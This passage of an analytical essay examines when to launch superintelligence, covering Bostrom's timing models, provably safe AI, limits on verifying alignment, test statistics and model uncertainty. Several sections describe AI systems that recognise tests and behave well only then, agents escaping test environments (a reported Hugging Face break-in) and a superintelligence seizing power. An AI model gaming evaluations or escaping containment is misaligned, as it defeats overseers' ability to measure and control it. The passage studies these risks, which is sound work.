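Launching after thirty years is twenty times safer than launching immediately, but life expectancy is lower because more than half of the people alive today die before the launch.

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If k were 0.01, another year of waiting would cut a 50 per cent risk by only half a percentage point, less than the roughly 1.2 points lost to ordinary deaths, so there would be no reason to wait. If the risk fell by 90 per cent a year, most of the danger would soon be gone, and the best wait would be 1.7 years. If it fell by 10 per cent a year (a k of about 0.105), the best wait would be 9.4 years.

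Waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but useful. With a starting risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years. (Bostrom's table has 14.3 years, apparently by mistake.) If the risk is above 97 per cent and never falls, people should never launch.

### What a distant year is worth

The calculation so far gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many economic models discount later benefits, and Bostrom tries a rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for launching now rather than never therefore drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

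Discounting usually lengthens the wait, because most of the benefit of a launch lies far in the future while the danger is immediate. It can shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better, because waiting postpones that improvement. The next table adds Bostrom's assumptions one at a time, for a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
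|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also make life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also make extra years worth progressively less | 8.4 years | 21% |

People may not value a 1,400-year life 35 times as much as a 40-year one, and the last row accounts for this. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Drawing on health economics, he values a life in proportion to its quality-adjusted, discounted length raised to the power 0.74.

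That is still a fairly bold attitude to risk. Doubling a lifespan multiplies its value by 2<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 1.67, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept about a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for a doubling. Without discounting, they would accept up to a 93 per cent risk of death to go from 40 to 1,400 years. With the same kind of curve, the highest acceptable risk for that extension is about 42 per cent for someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk for a doubling, and about 5 per cent for someone who would accept at most 1 per cent.

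The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, suspects that most people are even more cautious. If they were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects that most would find the question absurd rather than accept even 1 per cent. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's curve is no better evidence of what people would choose here, because the studies behind it did not cover human extinction.

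Risk aversion also matters in the economist Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). As Bostrom summarises it, Jones imagines a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

Suppose, for example, that life at present incomes is worth 5 units and the first doubling of income adds 1. If every later doubling also adds 1, the planner should accept up to a 17 per cent risk of extinction for the first doubling and nearly 7 per cent for the tenth. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before, the planner should still accept up to 17 per cent for the first but less than 0.03 per cent for the tenth, so a rich society with these preferences would soon switch the AI off.

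Jones found that the planner should tolerate much more total risk if the AI also reduces mortality. People who are already rich gain little from another doubling of income, but they gain a good deal from more years to enjoy their wealth. His result supports Bostrom's emphasis on longer lives and suggests that faster growth alone would be a much weaker reason to risk extinction.

### Learning from the finished system

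Safety research may speed up once researchers can study the system they intend to deploy, rather than only weaker ones. In his next model, Bostrom assumes that once this system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent a year for the following year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

With the slower of the two middle rates, a risk of 50 per cent would fall to 35 per cent after the first four months, 26 per cent a year later and 20 per cent five years after that. The best pause Bostrom finds in this case is about 1.3 years, which ends when the rapid progress does.

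Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up development. In one scenario, the system normally takes twenty years to build, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year in the meantime. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and development can't be sped up, the best plan is to pause for about eleven months once the system is built and launch at a risk of about 10 per cent. If development can be sped up without limit, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26 per cent. His cautious-sounding advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", here means launching almost twenty years sooner at two and a half times the risk.

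This result assumes that the finished system cannot cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. According to the first-attempt argument, that assumption is wrong because a superintelligence might be able to escape while researchers are still studying it, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. If the pause before launch is itself dangerous, there is less reason to hurry to reach it.

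Researchers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's model of testing, they begin by treating seven values for the risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, as equally likely. They run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 per cent risk fails four tests in five. These tests can identify very dangerous systems but are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. If a 10 per cent risk and a 20 per cent risk seemed equally likely beforehand, a single pass would raise the probability of the lower one only to 53 per cent.

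Bostrom concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to evidence, rather than set a launch date, because the test results are unknown in advance. They should launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they go badly. In one of his scenarios, the average pause under the best policy is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk is really 1 per cent and 8.9 years if it is really 99 per cent, so no fixed date could suit both cases.

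Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In that scenario it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 per cent. Both changes are improvements in the model, because good test results let people stop waiting when further delay would do more harm than good.

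Bostrom warns that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. His model also assumes that dangerous systems tend to fail the tests. A dangerous AI that recognised the tests and behaved well during them would pass and be launched early.

### Pauses that go wrong

In Bostrom's models, people can choose a launch date freely, but no one has that much control. He warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. It might move the work to less careful developers or, if it exempted national security, to the military. Computing power could keep growing during the pause and make progress more abrupt when it ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

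He finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months. In the model with rapid early progress, a pause of that length would cut a 50 per cent risk to about 35 per cent. Cutting it to 26 per cent would take a further year of work, which is longer than the lead allows. A government or an international agreement could impose a longer pause, but with a greater risk of the side effects he fears.

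Bostrom calls these dangers plausible but does not estimate how likely they are, so his list doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view.

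Haggstrom is not reassured by such disclaimers. He fears that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will treat the paper as a guide, while Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. A reader who remembers only the surgery analogy could indeed think that Bostrom had shown more than he did.

### Testing the inputs

Bostrom assumes in his models that superintelligence would cure ageing. Beyond a certain point, the exact lifespan hardly affects the timing. In the worked example, replacing 1,400 years with an endless life raises the launch threshold only from 19.4 to 20 per cent. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent and the best wait would rise to about twenty years. The case for hurrying therefore depends on his assumption that a successful launch would bring a very large gain in lifespan or quality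 of life.

A more serious problem is that Bostrom's models use a death rate well above the actual one. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 per cent of eight billion. His models use 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, which would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The figures differ because he turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk, although most people alive today are young enough to have a low risk for decades.

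This does not affect the 97 per cent figure, which depends only on life expectancy, but it does affect the timing of a launch, which depends on how many people die during the wait. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so 1 per cent a year is a reasonable rough figure for the next two decades. At that rate, the launch in the worked example comes after roughly eighteen years, at about 8 per cent risk, instead of after nine and a half years, at 19 per cent. Bostrom's tables therefore exaggerate the harm of waiting a few years.

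Medicine could also advance without superintelligence. If it halved the death rate in the original example from 1/40 to 1/80, the best wait would rise from about nine and a half to about sixteen years. Bostrom agrees that even the prospect of effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer delay. If people were confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait fifty years for a safer launch with less risk of dying than they now face over ten years. Less powerful AI might help to develop such treatments. But Bostrom works out what would follow from a medical breakthrough without estimating how likely one is, so his main results compare superintelligence with a world in which medicine hardly improves.

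The most uncertain input is k, the rate at which safety improves. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and Bostrom's death rate, waiting is worthwhile only if k is above about 2.4 per cent a year. With a death rate of 1 per cent, the threshold falls to about 0.9 per cent. Nobody has measured k for superintelligence, and it would depend partly on how much researchers accomplished during the delay.

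A wrong guess about k could lead people to wait too long or launch too soon. Suppose they wait nine and a half years because they expect k to be 0.1, but it turns out to be 0.02. The risk would still be 41 per cent, and on Bostrom's other assumptions they would have done better to launch at the start. If they launch at the start because they expect no progress, but k would have been 0.1, they accept a 50 per cent risk that waiting would have reduced to 19 per cent. Even if they knew k, they could follow the rule only if someone could tell a system with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone from one with a 50 per cent chance.

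## Whether safety can be shown in advance by proof or by testing

Developers could try to tell those two systems apart before launch by proving how each will behave, or by running each one many times and counting the failures. A proof can cover every situation, but its guarantee holds only where its assumptions about the world are true. Tests depend less on such assumptions because they take place in the real world, but they cover only the situations that somebody tried.

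### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that dangerous AI systems carry quantified guarantees of safety. The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what happens when the AI acts, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces either a proof that the AI meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, in both cases assuming that the world model is right.

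One proposed example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before anyone synthesises them. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification forbids sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. For each sequence, the AI must verify whether the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Under this approach, nobody needs to understand an AI's inner workings, as long as the verifier can show that the AI or its output meets the specification.

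The specification is hard to write because "harm" has no exact definition. Großmann imagines a model building a secure chat program under orders not to attack any software. It notices an unknown flaw in a popular code library and avoids it with an odd workaround. The model has attacked nothing, but the workaround may reveal where the flaw is. Writing down all human values would be harder still. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that once there are enough candidate objectives or enough agents, no amount of computing power removes the work of reaching agreement, so designers have to choose which objectives to include.

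The world model can also be wrong. In another of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how a protein binds to its target. The work is harmless until a new pathogen emerges that depends on a similar binding. The world model could not have included this pathogen because it did not exist yet.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the model's chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With an error of 0.1 per cent per step, a proof that covers 1,000 steps guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of safety. Raising that to 99.9 per cent would require an error of about one in a million per step. They also suggest approving a system for a limited period and switching to a safe backup if the world model's predictions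 start to fail. A 100-step period raises the guarantee to 90 per cent, but ten such periods in a row bring it back to 37 per cent unless the checks in between catch the model's errors.

The world may be too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out an elaborate takeover would itself need to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the AI needs to find just one route that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful route.

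### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of a very powerful AI. They want computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets its specification. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one program that checks proofs across mathematics is only 300 lines long. People who trust the checker could therefore let an AI they do not trust write both the program and its proof. Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they expect that other AI systems would usually extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

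Their argument that only proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which any statement that is true in every world consistent with a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a hostile superintelligence may find it. The inference is sound for a finite computer that the axioms describe completely. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists, because even the shortest proof may be too long for anyone to find. And if the axioms describe the world incompletely, the absence of a proof shows only that the property fails in some world consistent with them, which may not be ours.

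Dalrymple led a programme based on these ideas at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would reduce the risks of other AI systems and come with guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. It planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme moved away from that plan in late 2025, put more effort into mathematical tools, and focused its applications mainly on cybersecurity.

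ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now describes an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products such as software. In support, ARIA cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program on its own, a job that would have taken an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. In mid-2026 ARIA was still turning the toolkit into usable infrastructure. Software is the natural place to start, because programmers can often state exactly what a program must do. A guarantee for an AI that acts among people would need a far more ambitious world model and specification.

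### What a proof depends on

The rowhammer attack defeated a correct proof about computer memory by disturbing a cell through its neighbours. Engineers could repair the proof by adding this effect to the world model. For example, they could assume that a cell keeps its contents if its neighbours change fewer than N times between memory refreshes, and design the hardware to enforce that limit. The new proof would still depend on N being right for every chip, including old ones, and on the engineers having missed no other physical effect. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems through their hardware, and they discuss extending proofs down to the physical level. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, worries that a revision of physics could make such a proof irrelevant. Rowhammer required no new physics, because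 it exploited an effect that the circuit diagram left out.

Researchers can sometimes measure how often an assumption holds. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents machine-checked guarantees for software built around language models. One guarantee concerns how much editing a text changes its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text in the software. It assumes a certain inequality, which held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but for only 20 to 30 per cent of short queries designed to cause trouble. The proof is correct in both cases, but it gives the least protection for the kind of input an attacker would be likely to use.

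### Impossibility results

Several researchers argue that no method can verify alignment in general. They often start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No checking program can determine for every program whether it will ever send a missile-launch order. Suppose one could. For any harmless calculation, we could write a program that performs the calculation and then sends the order. The checker would classify this program as dangerous exactly when the calculation eventually finishes. We could therefore use the checker to determine whether any given calculation finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do.

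The theorem rules out a universal checker, but people can still verify individual programs. For example, reading a program that prints "no" and stops is enough to show that it will never send a launch order. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, points out that the theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, which have limited memory and precision. For these finite systems, the obstacle is how long verification may take. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that checking a system in one fixed, finite environment is possible in principle but generally impractical, and that no single method can cover all finite environments.

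*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents a proof that deciding whether a system is safe on every input is "coNP-complete". A single bad input disproves safety, but no known method can always confirm safety quickly. If an AI's behaviour depends on 100 yes-or-no facts about its situation, checking all 2<sup>100</sup> possible combinations at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

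These worst-case results concern how fast a method can verify the hardest system anyone could give it. Yao defends worst-case analysis on the ground that a powerful AI will search for rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input a given system could meet, but not about the hardest system to verify, since developers can choose which system to build. For example, programmers can prove that a sorting program works on every possible list because they write it in a form that makes the proof manageable.

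Training may produce a system that is hard to verify, and a malicious designer could hide a flaw. But developers can refuse to deploy any system they cannot verify.

Yao's other claims are weaker than they look. One claim is that verification remains just as hard when people tolerate a small error rate, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the lowest error rate a faulty system could have. With 100 equally likely yes-or-no facts, that rate is about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, so the tolerance allows no errors at all. Yao also claims that robustly safe networks occupy zero volume in the space of possible networks. But a network that refuses every request by a wide margin will still refuse after a slight change to its weights, so some safe networks occupy a positive volume.

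### Soundness, completeness and speed

Agarwal argues that no verification method can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound method never certifies a misaligned system, a complete method never rejects an aligned one, and a tractable method always finishes in a reasonable time. Existing methods can achieve any two of these properties.

Part of the argument is that a quick method can try only finitely many inputs, and a flaw may lie between them. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that answers 1 to every number above some threshold and 0 to the rest. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 and one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so tests on other inputs cannot distinguish them. But a tester who knows the 0.05 limit can distinguish them with one test, on the input 0.05. A few tests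 can therefore settle infinitely many cases if the tester knows enough about how the system works, but nobody yet knows that much about a large neural network.

A verifier can also use a network's weights to calculate limits on its output for a whole region of inputs. Agarwal tried this on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 internal units, whose output was supposed to stay at or above 0.5 throughout a square region. The method certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region. Because it certifies only what it can prove, it gave no verdict on squares covering 64 per cent or more.

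When a system could be dangerous, completeness is the easiest of the three properties to give up, because rejecting a safe system usually does less harm than certifying a dangerous one. A regulator could require a sound, quick method and reject every system the method failed to certify. This is compatible with the impossibility results, but the regulator might end up rejecting every system capable enough to be useful.

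### Is approximate alignment good enough?

Großmann accepts that the worst-case results do not rule out success with restricted systems, and that many uses of AI do not require perfect behaviour. But he argues that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment across the open-ended conditions of real deployment. He also denies that approximate alignment would solve the problem in practice, because rare failures accumulate when people use a system millions of times. AI systems that copy themselves could spread a failure further, and competition may favour persistence over alignment.

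The answer depends on how far failures spread. Suppose each failure causes r further failures on average. If r is 0.5, one initial failure leads to two in total, counting the first, and if r is 0.9, it leads to ten. In both cases, making initial failures ten times rarer makes the total ten times smaller. If r is above 1, a single failure can keep multiplying until somebody stops it, so making initial failures rarer mostly delays the harm. Großmann does not estimate anything like r, so he identifies a danger without showing how many systems it affects. Approximate alignment may well be enough for a chatbot whose errors don't cause further errors, but not for a system that can copy itself faster than people can shut down the copies.

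### How many tests are enough

Testing can limit how often a system fails without proving that it never will. Suppose each trial has an independent probability p of failure. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

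Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below about three in 1,000, and a claim of one in a million requires about three million such trials. If one trial fails, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/n.

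Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without needing a test driver's help probably fails less than once per million miles. That is fairly weak evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one. Deaths are rarer still. If human drivers caused one death per 100 million miles, showing that driverless cars were no worse would take 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars, each driving 100,000 miles a year, would need three years to cover that distance, and a major software update during that time could force the developer to start again.

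Such tests cannot practically show that airliners meet the American limit of one catastrophic technical failure in a billion flight-hours. Supporting that claim would take three billion flight-hours without a failure of this kind, or about 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying non-stop.

Engineers can reduce the number of trials they need by testing parts separately. If a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail at once, and each fails once in about 32,000 uses, both fail together about once in a billion. Roughly 95,000 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support those figures, compared with three billion trials of the pair. But this works only if the safeguards fail independently, and testing that directly would again take billions of trials.

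### When the trials are not representative

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to the cars, which would make a good test record a less reliable guide to safety. Attackers also look for inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore argues that when a system scores 99.9 per cent, the 0.1 per cent of cases it failed are more informative than the score.

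A system that can recognise tests creates a worse problem, because it may behave well only when it detects one. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts about evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that training on such texts can inflate a safety score, although a higher refusal rate alone does not show that the models would behave worse in real use.

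Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in the rest as often as it would in real use. After n clean trials, the rule of three then gives an upper limit on its real failure rate of 3/(n(1 − a)) instead of 3/n. If the model recognises 99 per cent of tests, three million clean trials support a limit of one in 10,000 rather than one in a million. If it recognises them all, no number of clean trials supports any limit.

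More realistic tests would reduce *a*. But a realistic test of whether a superintelligence would seize power would have to give it a real chance to do so, and nobody could safely run that test even once, let alone three million times.

With better theory, fewer tests could support broader conclusions. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better understanding of engineering later cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. They hope that a theory of how neural networks generalise, or better tools for reading their internal workings, could similarly justify conclusions about untested situations.

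### What follows from these limits

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody should build a superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI*, he argues that even if someone built a safe one, they could not prove it was safe. A ban follows from this only if nobody may deploy such a system without proof of safety. Yudkowsky and Soares also think such a proof is probably impossible, but their call to stop development does not rely on that premise.

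Others do not demand certainty. Agarwal observes that all current alignment evaluations already work without it, since they estimate how often a system fails against imperfect measures of alignment. Yao calls proceeding on such evidence "blind risk". Großmann wants society to monitor the effects of AI continuously and make its institutions more resilient, rather than wait for a solution to alignment that may never come. This is reasonable where people can recover from failures, but resilience helps little if a failure leaves nobody able to respond.

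Another option is to accept guarantees that hold under stated assumptions. Agarwal would require every safety claim to state what kind of guarantee it offers, which inputs and specification it covers, and what it leaves out. Yao's option of limiting an AI's abilities until verification becomes feasible also fits this approach, as do the more modest projects that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, such as verified remote off-switches and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. These safeguards could restrain a powerful AI even if the AI itself were unverified. Each would still rest on assumptions about hardware and the physical world, as the memory proof did. Engineers could list those assumptions and test some of them separately, but someone would have to assign a probability to the rest.

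## How to estimate risk when the assumptions may be wrong

A developer who assigns a probability to every listed assumption may still have left one out, chosen the wrong theory or made an arithmetic mistake. Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind a risk estimate is wrong. When the estimate is very low, this chance can matter far more than the estimate.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that takes it into account. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

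P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given that". A safety argument supplies only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer argues that a new AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument rests on a false assumption, and that a catastrophe is 10 per cent likely if it does. The case where the assumptions hold adds 0.000001 × 0.95 to the total risk, or just under one in a million. The case where an assumption is false adds 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. The total is therefore about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that an assumption is false.

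Refining the original calculation would hardly reduce the total. Cutting the first figure from one in a million to one in a billion would still leave the total at about 0.5 per cent, whereas halving the chance of a false assumption would halve it. The correction matters much less when the original estimate is already high. With the same figures of 5 and 10 per cent, the 2.6 per cent estimate by the critic of Yudkowsky and Soares would rise only to about 3 per cent.

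Ord and colleagues distinguish between errors in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An AI safety argument could similarly rest on a wrong theory of what training does, omit a way for the AI to get out of the test environment, or include a miscalculated failure rate.

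### Strange matter and black holes

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a test case for their method. Some people feared that a collider could produce a "strangelet", a clump of exotic matter that might convert the Earth into the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, many at much higher energies, and have not destroyed the Moon or the stars we can see.

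A 1999 analysis along these lines put the risk of disaster from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about thirty steps, and if each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the estimated risk. This leaves the figure of two in a billion with little support, although the chance of disaster isn't itself 0.3 per cent, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

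The argument did turn out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, even if collisions often destroyed planets. The Earth's survival was therefore weaker evidence than the physicists had assumed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the analysis and found that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so in this case the flaw had not hidden a danger.

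The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it would create a black hole. Physicists answered with three arguments, all of which would have to fail for a disaster to happen. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, it would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

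Ord and colleagues praised this structure but wanted more analysis. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the LHC. The probability of a disaster that killed all 6.5 billion people alive would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

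Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No argument by fallible people can support such a number. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were one in a trillion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a trillion, the risk from a flawed argument would be 10<sup>−24</sup>, which is 10<sup>16</sup> times higher than 10<sup>−40</sup>.

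However, the demand for a justified 0.15 per cent seems strict. Most errors in a physics paper would not make black holes form, survive and grow, so there was some reason to expect a low chance of disaster even if the argument failed. The LHC has since run without causing a disaster, although this is weaker evidence than it appears, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom give.

### Where the chance of a flaw could come from

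The 5 per cent in the AI example cannot be measured directly. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers to estimate the minimum share of papers with serious flaws. The raw rate in a large medical database was about six in 100,000, but a statistical model gave an estimate of between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. Minor errors are more common still. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from two leading journals were wrong, mostly because of rounding or copying mistakes that need not change a paper's conclusion.

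Developers could also count how often their own safety arguments have failed. If *f* of *n* earlier arguments failed, a simple estimate of the chance that the next one fails is (f + 1)/(n + 2). This assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the count. Twenty arguments without a failure would give 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, close to the figure in the example. One failure among the twenty would double the estimate.

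After a failure, a developer might fix the fault and start counting again. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. If the first argument failed, a developer who started again would need 20 successes to bring the estimate down to 4.5 per cent, while one who kept the failure in the record would need 41.

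By this standard, the incidents of July 2026 should count against later safety arguments even after the repairs. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways its tests did not capture, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI's test environments could not contain its agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that nobody should rely on such environments alone to contain highly capable models. But the record may also make safety arguments look more reliable than they are, because an argument about a weak system can contain a serious flaw that the system is too weak to expose.

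When there is no useful record, the risk estimate has to come from expert judgment. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends this practice by pointing out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Managers deciding whether to launch cannot avoid using rough probabilities, because not launching is also a choice. The quality of those probabilities still depends on who supplies them, and experts who hope for a particular answer are more likely to build a model that produces it.

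### Assuming the worst

The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is usually the hardest number to estimate. Engineers who assess critical software sometimes avoid estimating such numbers by working out the worst conclusion compatible with their beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, to find the lowest confidence a sceptical assessor could have after a series of successful tests.

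The same reasoning gives a simple limit. Suppose an assessor is only 1 − x confident that the probability of failure is at most p. At worst, the probability is exactly p if the assessor is right, and failure is certain otherwise. The expected probability of failure is then

(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp.

With x = 0.05 and p = one in a million, the limit is just over 5 per cent, and it can never fall below x, however small p is. An assessor whose argument gives a risk of one in 10,000 would need to be about 99.91 per cent confident in that argument to support an overall figure of one in 1,000.

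A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce x, but how much depends on whether the two arguments share weaknesses. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, and the system is safe if either is sound. If the flaws are independent, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both arguments are flawed. If nobody knows how the flaws are related, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, would use an upper limit that does not assume independence. That limit is the smaller of the two separate chances, here 5 per cent, so in the worst case the second argument does not reduce x.

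*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows how to calculate the risk between these extremes. The chance that both arguments fail equals the product of their separate chances plus their covariance, which measures how far they fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail about 2.6 per cent of the time. In the original example, the second argument would then cut the total risk from 0.5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent, compared with 0.025 per cent if the flaws were independent.

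### Two mistakes about ignorance

In *MR Tries the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2023) described the common mistake of arguing that because nobody can predict the outcome, things will be fine. If astronomers saw an enormous alien starship approaching the Earth, nobody would know what was about to happen, but that would be no reason to relax. In the formula, making this mistake means setting the chance of catastrophe given a flaw to zero.

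Alexander was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued in *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History* (2023) that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. People who saw the first printing presses had no real idea what printing would change. Cowen regarded every specific future, including extinction by AI, as a distant possibility, and was unimpressed by detailed arguments for any one of them.

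But he also expected great disruption, and thought that an unusually stable period of history was ending whether or not America built advanced AI. If America held back, China might go ahead. On this view, every option is uncertain, and a pause would not be safe either. This is a much better argument than the one Alexander called the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, but it is about the alternatives to AI development and is not a reason to think that a catastrophe is improbable.

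Cowen's point about specific futures is also limited, because many unlikely futures can add up to a substantial risk. If AI could cause a catastrophe in a hundred mutually exclusive ways, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, the total probability would be 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the total is tiny needs evidence, such as the fact that earlier technologies did not wipe out humanity, though people can dispute how well that applies to a machine more capable than its makers.

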